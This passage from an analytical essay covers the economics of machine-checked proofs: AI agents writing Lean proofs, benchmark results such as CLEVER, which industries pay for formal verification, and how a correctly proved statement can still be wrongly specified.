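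Those figures greatly understate what agents can now do, because each attempt was a single output of at most 32,000 tokens, while PSI's system worked for days. GPT-5.5 also did better than models built specifically to write Lean proofs, so a developer may not need a separate model for formal work.

Models do better when they solve a problem before formalizing the solution. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), three models succeeded in 10 of 63 attempts when they wrote Lean directly, and in 20 of 63 when they first wrote a proof in ordinary language. These two steps resemble Kim and Lee's solver and translator, except that Lean tests the translation. On one problem about an integral, all three models found the right argument, but their Lean files contained "sorry", a keyword that marks a gap in a proof. A buyer who required a finished Lean proof would have received no acceptable answer to that problem.

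*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports a similar result from a contest for people using AI. The first correct solutions to three of the questions had no Lean proof, so a rule requiring one would have delayed those answers.

For simple programs, much of the accuracy lost by requiring proofs has been recovered. A benchmark called CLEVER takes 161 short programming tasks and asks for three things in Lean: a specification (an exact statement of what the program must do), the program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. In 2024, leading models writing ordinary code without proofs already passed the tests for about 90% of the tasks on which CLEVER is based. CLEVER's creators reported in 2025 that the best systems completed only one of the 161 tasks in full. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that agents completed as many as 59 by May 2026.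 Faults in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures, and on tasks without faults the agents succeeded between 75% and 96% of the time.

Agents achieve this partly by trying repeatedly and correcting their proofs after Lean rejects them, so they avoid some of the former loss of accuracy by using more computing. There is less evidence on how much the extra computing costs. OpenAI's average result in October took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of that very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI did not say how much more it spent on Lean proofs.

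Human time used to be the largest expense in producing machine-checked proofs, and the amount needed is falling fast. In 2009 the team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, reported that designing and writing it had taken 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 11 more, plus 9 for tools that other projects could reuse. In 2026 the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety check for Move, a language for financial programs. According to slides from the project behind Lean (2026), the work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas, while Claude mostly repaired proofs and handled routine cases.

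### Who pays for proofs

Chipmakers were among the first to pay for formal checking on a large scale, because they bear the losses from their own errors. In 1994 Intel offered to replace Pentium chips that had a flaw in division, which cost it $475 million. It later made formal proof its main way of checking the part of its Core i7 processor that does calculations. Other chip designers bought verification software from Jasper, which Cadence acquired in 2014 for about $170 million.

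Aircraft makers pay for formal proof partly because of regulation. Since 2011, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software has let them replace some tests with formal proof. The German company AbsInt sells a compiler called CompCert, with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. That machine code usually runs somewhat slower than code from the best ordinary compilers, so a buyer gives up performance for the proof.

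But Airbus had already been giving up performance to make its code checkable, compiling its flight control software without optimization so that people could match the machine code to the source. In 2011 Ricardo Bedin França and colleagues, some of them at Airbus, found that CompCert reduced the worst-case running time by about 12%. For Airbus, the proof replaced a way of checking that had made the software slower.

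In cryptography, buyers can sometimes get a proof without losing speed. Google's Chrome browser has used formally verified code for part of its encryption since 2018, and the code runs about as fast as the best hand-written versions. Academic researchers had published the code, so Google did not have to buy it.

Companies that run financial programs on blockchains pay for verification. In 2022, members of the lending platform Aave voted to give the verification company Certora a contract worth more than $1 million. An error in such a program can let a thief take customers' money within minutes, often with no way to recover it, so L is very large.

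Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a formal check on the answers of language models themselves. The customer supplies a policy document, and the service turns it into logical rules for the customer to review. Suppose a company grants parental leave after 12 months' service. An employee who started on March 1 asks a chatbot about taking leave from December 1, and it replies that they can. The check works as follows:

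1. A language model extracts the facts from the conversation: nine months' service, and a claim that the employee is eligible.
2. A solver, a program that applies logical rules, compares them with the rule that eligibility requires at least 12 months.
3. The solver finds a contradiction, and the chatbot can correct its answer.

The company can keep its existing chatbot and pay AWS to run the check. AWS made the service generally available in August 2025 and names the consulting firm PwC as a user. AWS does not report revenue for individual products, so the launch is some evidence that it expects demand but little evidence of how much there is. AWS also uses similar methods to check whether customers' access settings expose their data. In 2022 it reported about a billion such checks a day, but many are included in other services, so those customers never have to decide what a proof is worth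 to them.

Investors have put large sums into companies that make AI for formal mathematics. Harmonic, for example, raised $120 million in November 2025. But investment reflects expected sales, and Harmonic, as a private company, does not have to publish its actual sales. Developers may also value proof checkers for their own use. Google DeepMind used the proof checker Lean to check proofs when it trained its AlphaProof system by reinforcement learning, because a model can't earn a reward from Lean just by sounding convincing.

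### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

A kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is what the buyer wanted. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) shows this with a deliberately wrong version of the Goldbach conjecture. The actual conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

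The correct statement is that for every such number n there are primes p and q with p + q = n. Karazoupis's version in effect required p + q − n = 0. These are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic but not in Lean. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so any subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. If n is 20, the primes 3 and 3 pass the test because 6 − 20 counts as 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the error was in the statement it proved.

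A statement that is too strong is less dangerous than one that is too weak. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally includes zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ disproves it. Nobody can prove that version, so people discover the mistake when every attempt fails. If the statement is too weak, a model may prove it easily, and everyone may accept the proof without noticing the mistake.

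The same can happen with useful software. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, and proved its version correct for every possible input, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. The theorem guarantees that compressing up to a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged in both steps would also satisfy the theorem but save no space, so a buyer would need test results as well as the proof. The new version also passed zlib's ordinary tests.

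Experts often make such mistakes. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. The tasks were short and self-contained, and people had written the specifications by hand.

AI is getting better at writing formal statements, at least for standard material. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean could read 87.2% of the translations, but two AI judges agreed that only 57.7% had the intended meaning. A closer review of 54 rejected translations from two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found a real error in only four.

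Research-level statements are harder to formalize. The smaller open models in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) matched the project's own statement at most 39% of the time. Lean could read 78% of the statements one model produced, but only 29% of them matched.

Even reading a finished statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To know what Axiom proved, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. This reading is the part of c, the buyer's cost of checking, that Lean cannot remove.

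### How much commercial work has an exact specification

Formal checking suits work where people can agree in advance on what counts as correct, such as arithmetic, encryption, access rules and many tax or benefit calculations. Among the answers in earlier sections, a program could verify the enoxaparin dose against the formula on its label, or the $280 travel payment against the government's rates.

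It could not verify forecasts, such as the 14% bleeding risk or a borrower's chance of repaying, because no rule determines the right number for one person. It also could not settle most questions of judgment, such as whether a court decision supports an argument.

Many business rules fall between these extremes. An employer can formalize "12 months' service", but someone has to decide whether three weeks is "reasonable notice". Even among CLEVER's small programming tasks, 13 had descriptions with more than one reasonable reading. To formalize an ambiguous rule, a company has to choose one reading, and it may prefer to keep the flexibility.

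A supplier can prove part of an answer. Tax software could guarantee that it used the published rates and did the arithmetic correctly, then ask an accountant whether a particular dinner was a business expense. The accountant would have less to check, but the question most likely to lead to a dispute would still depend on human judgment.
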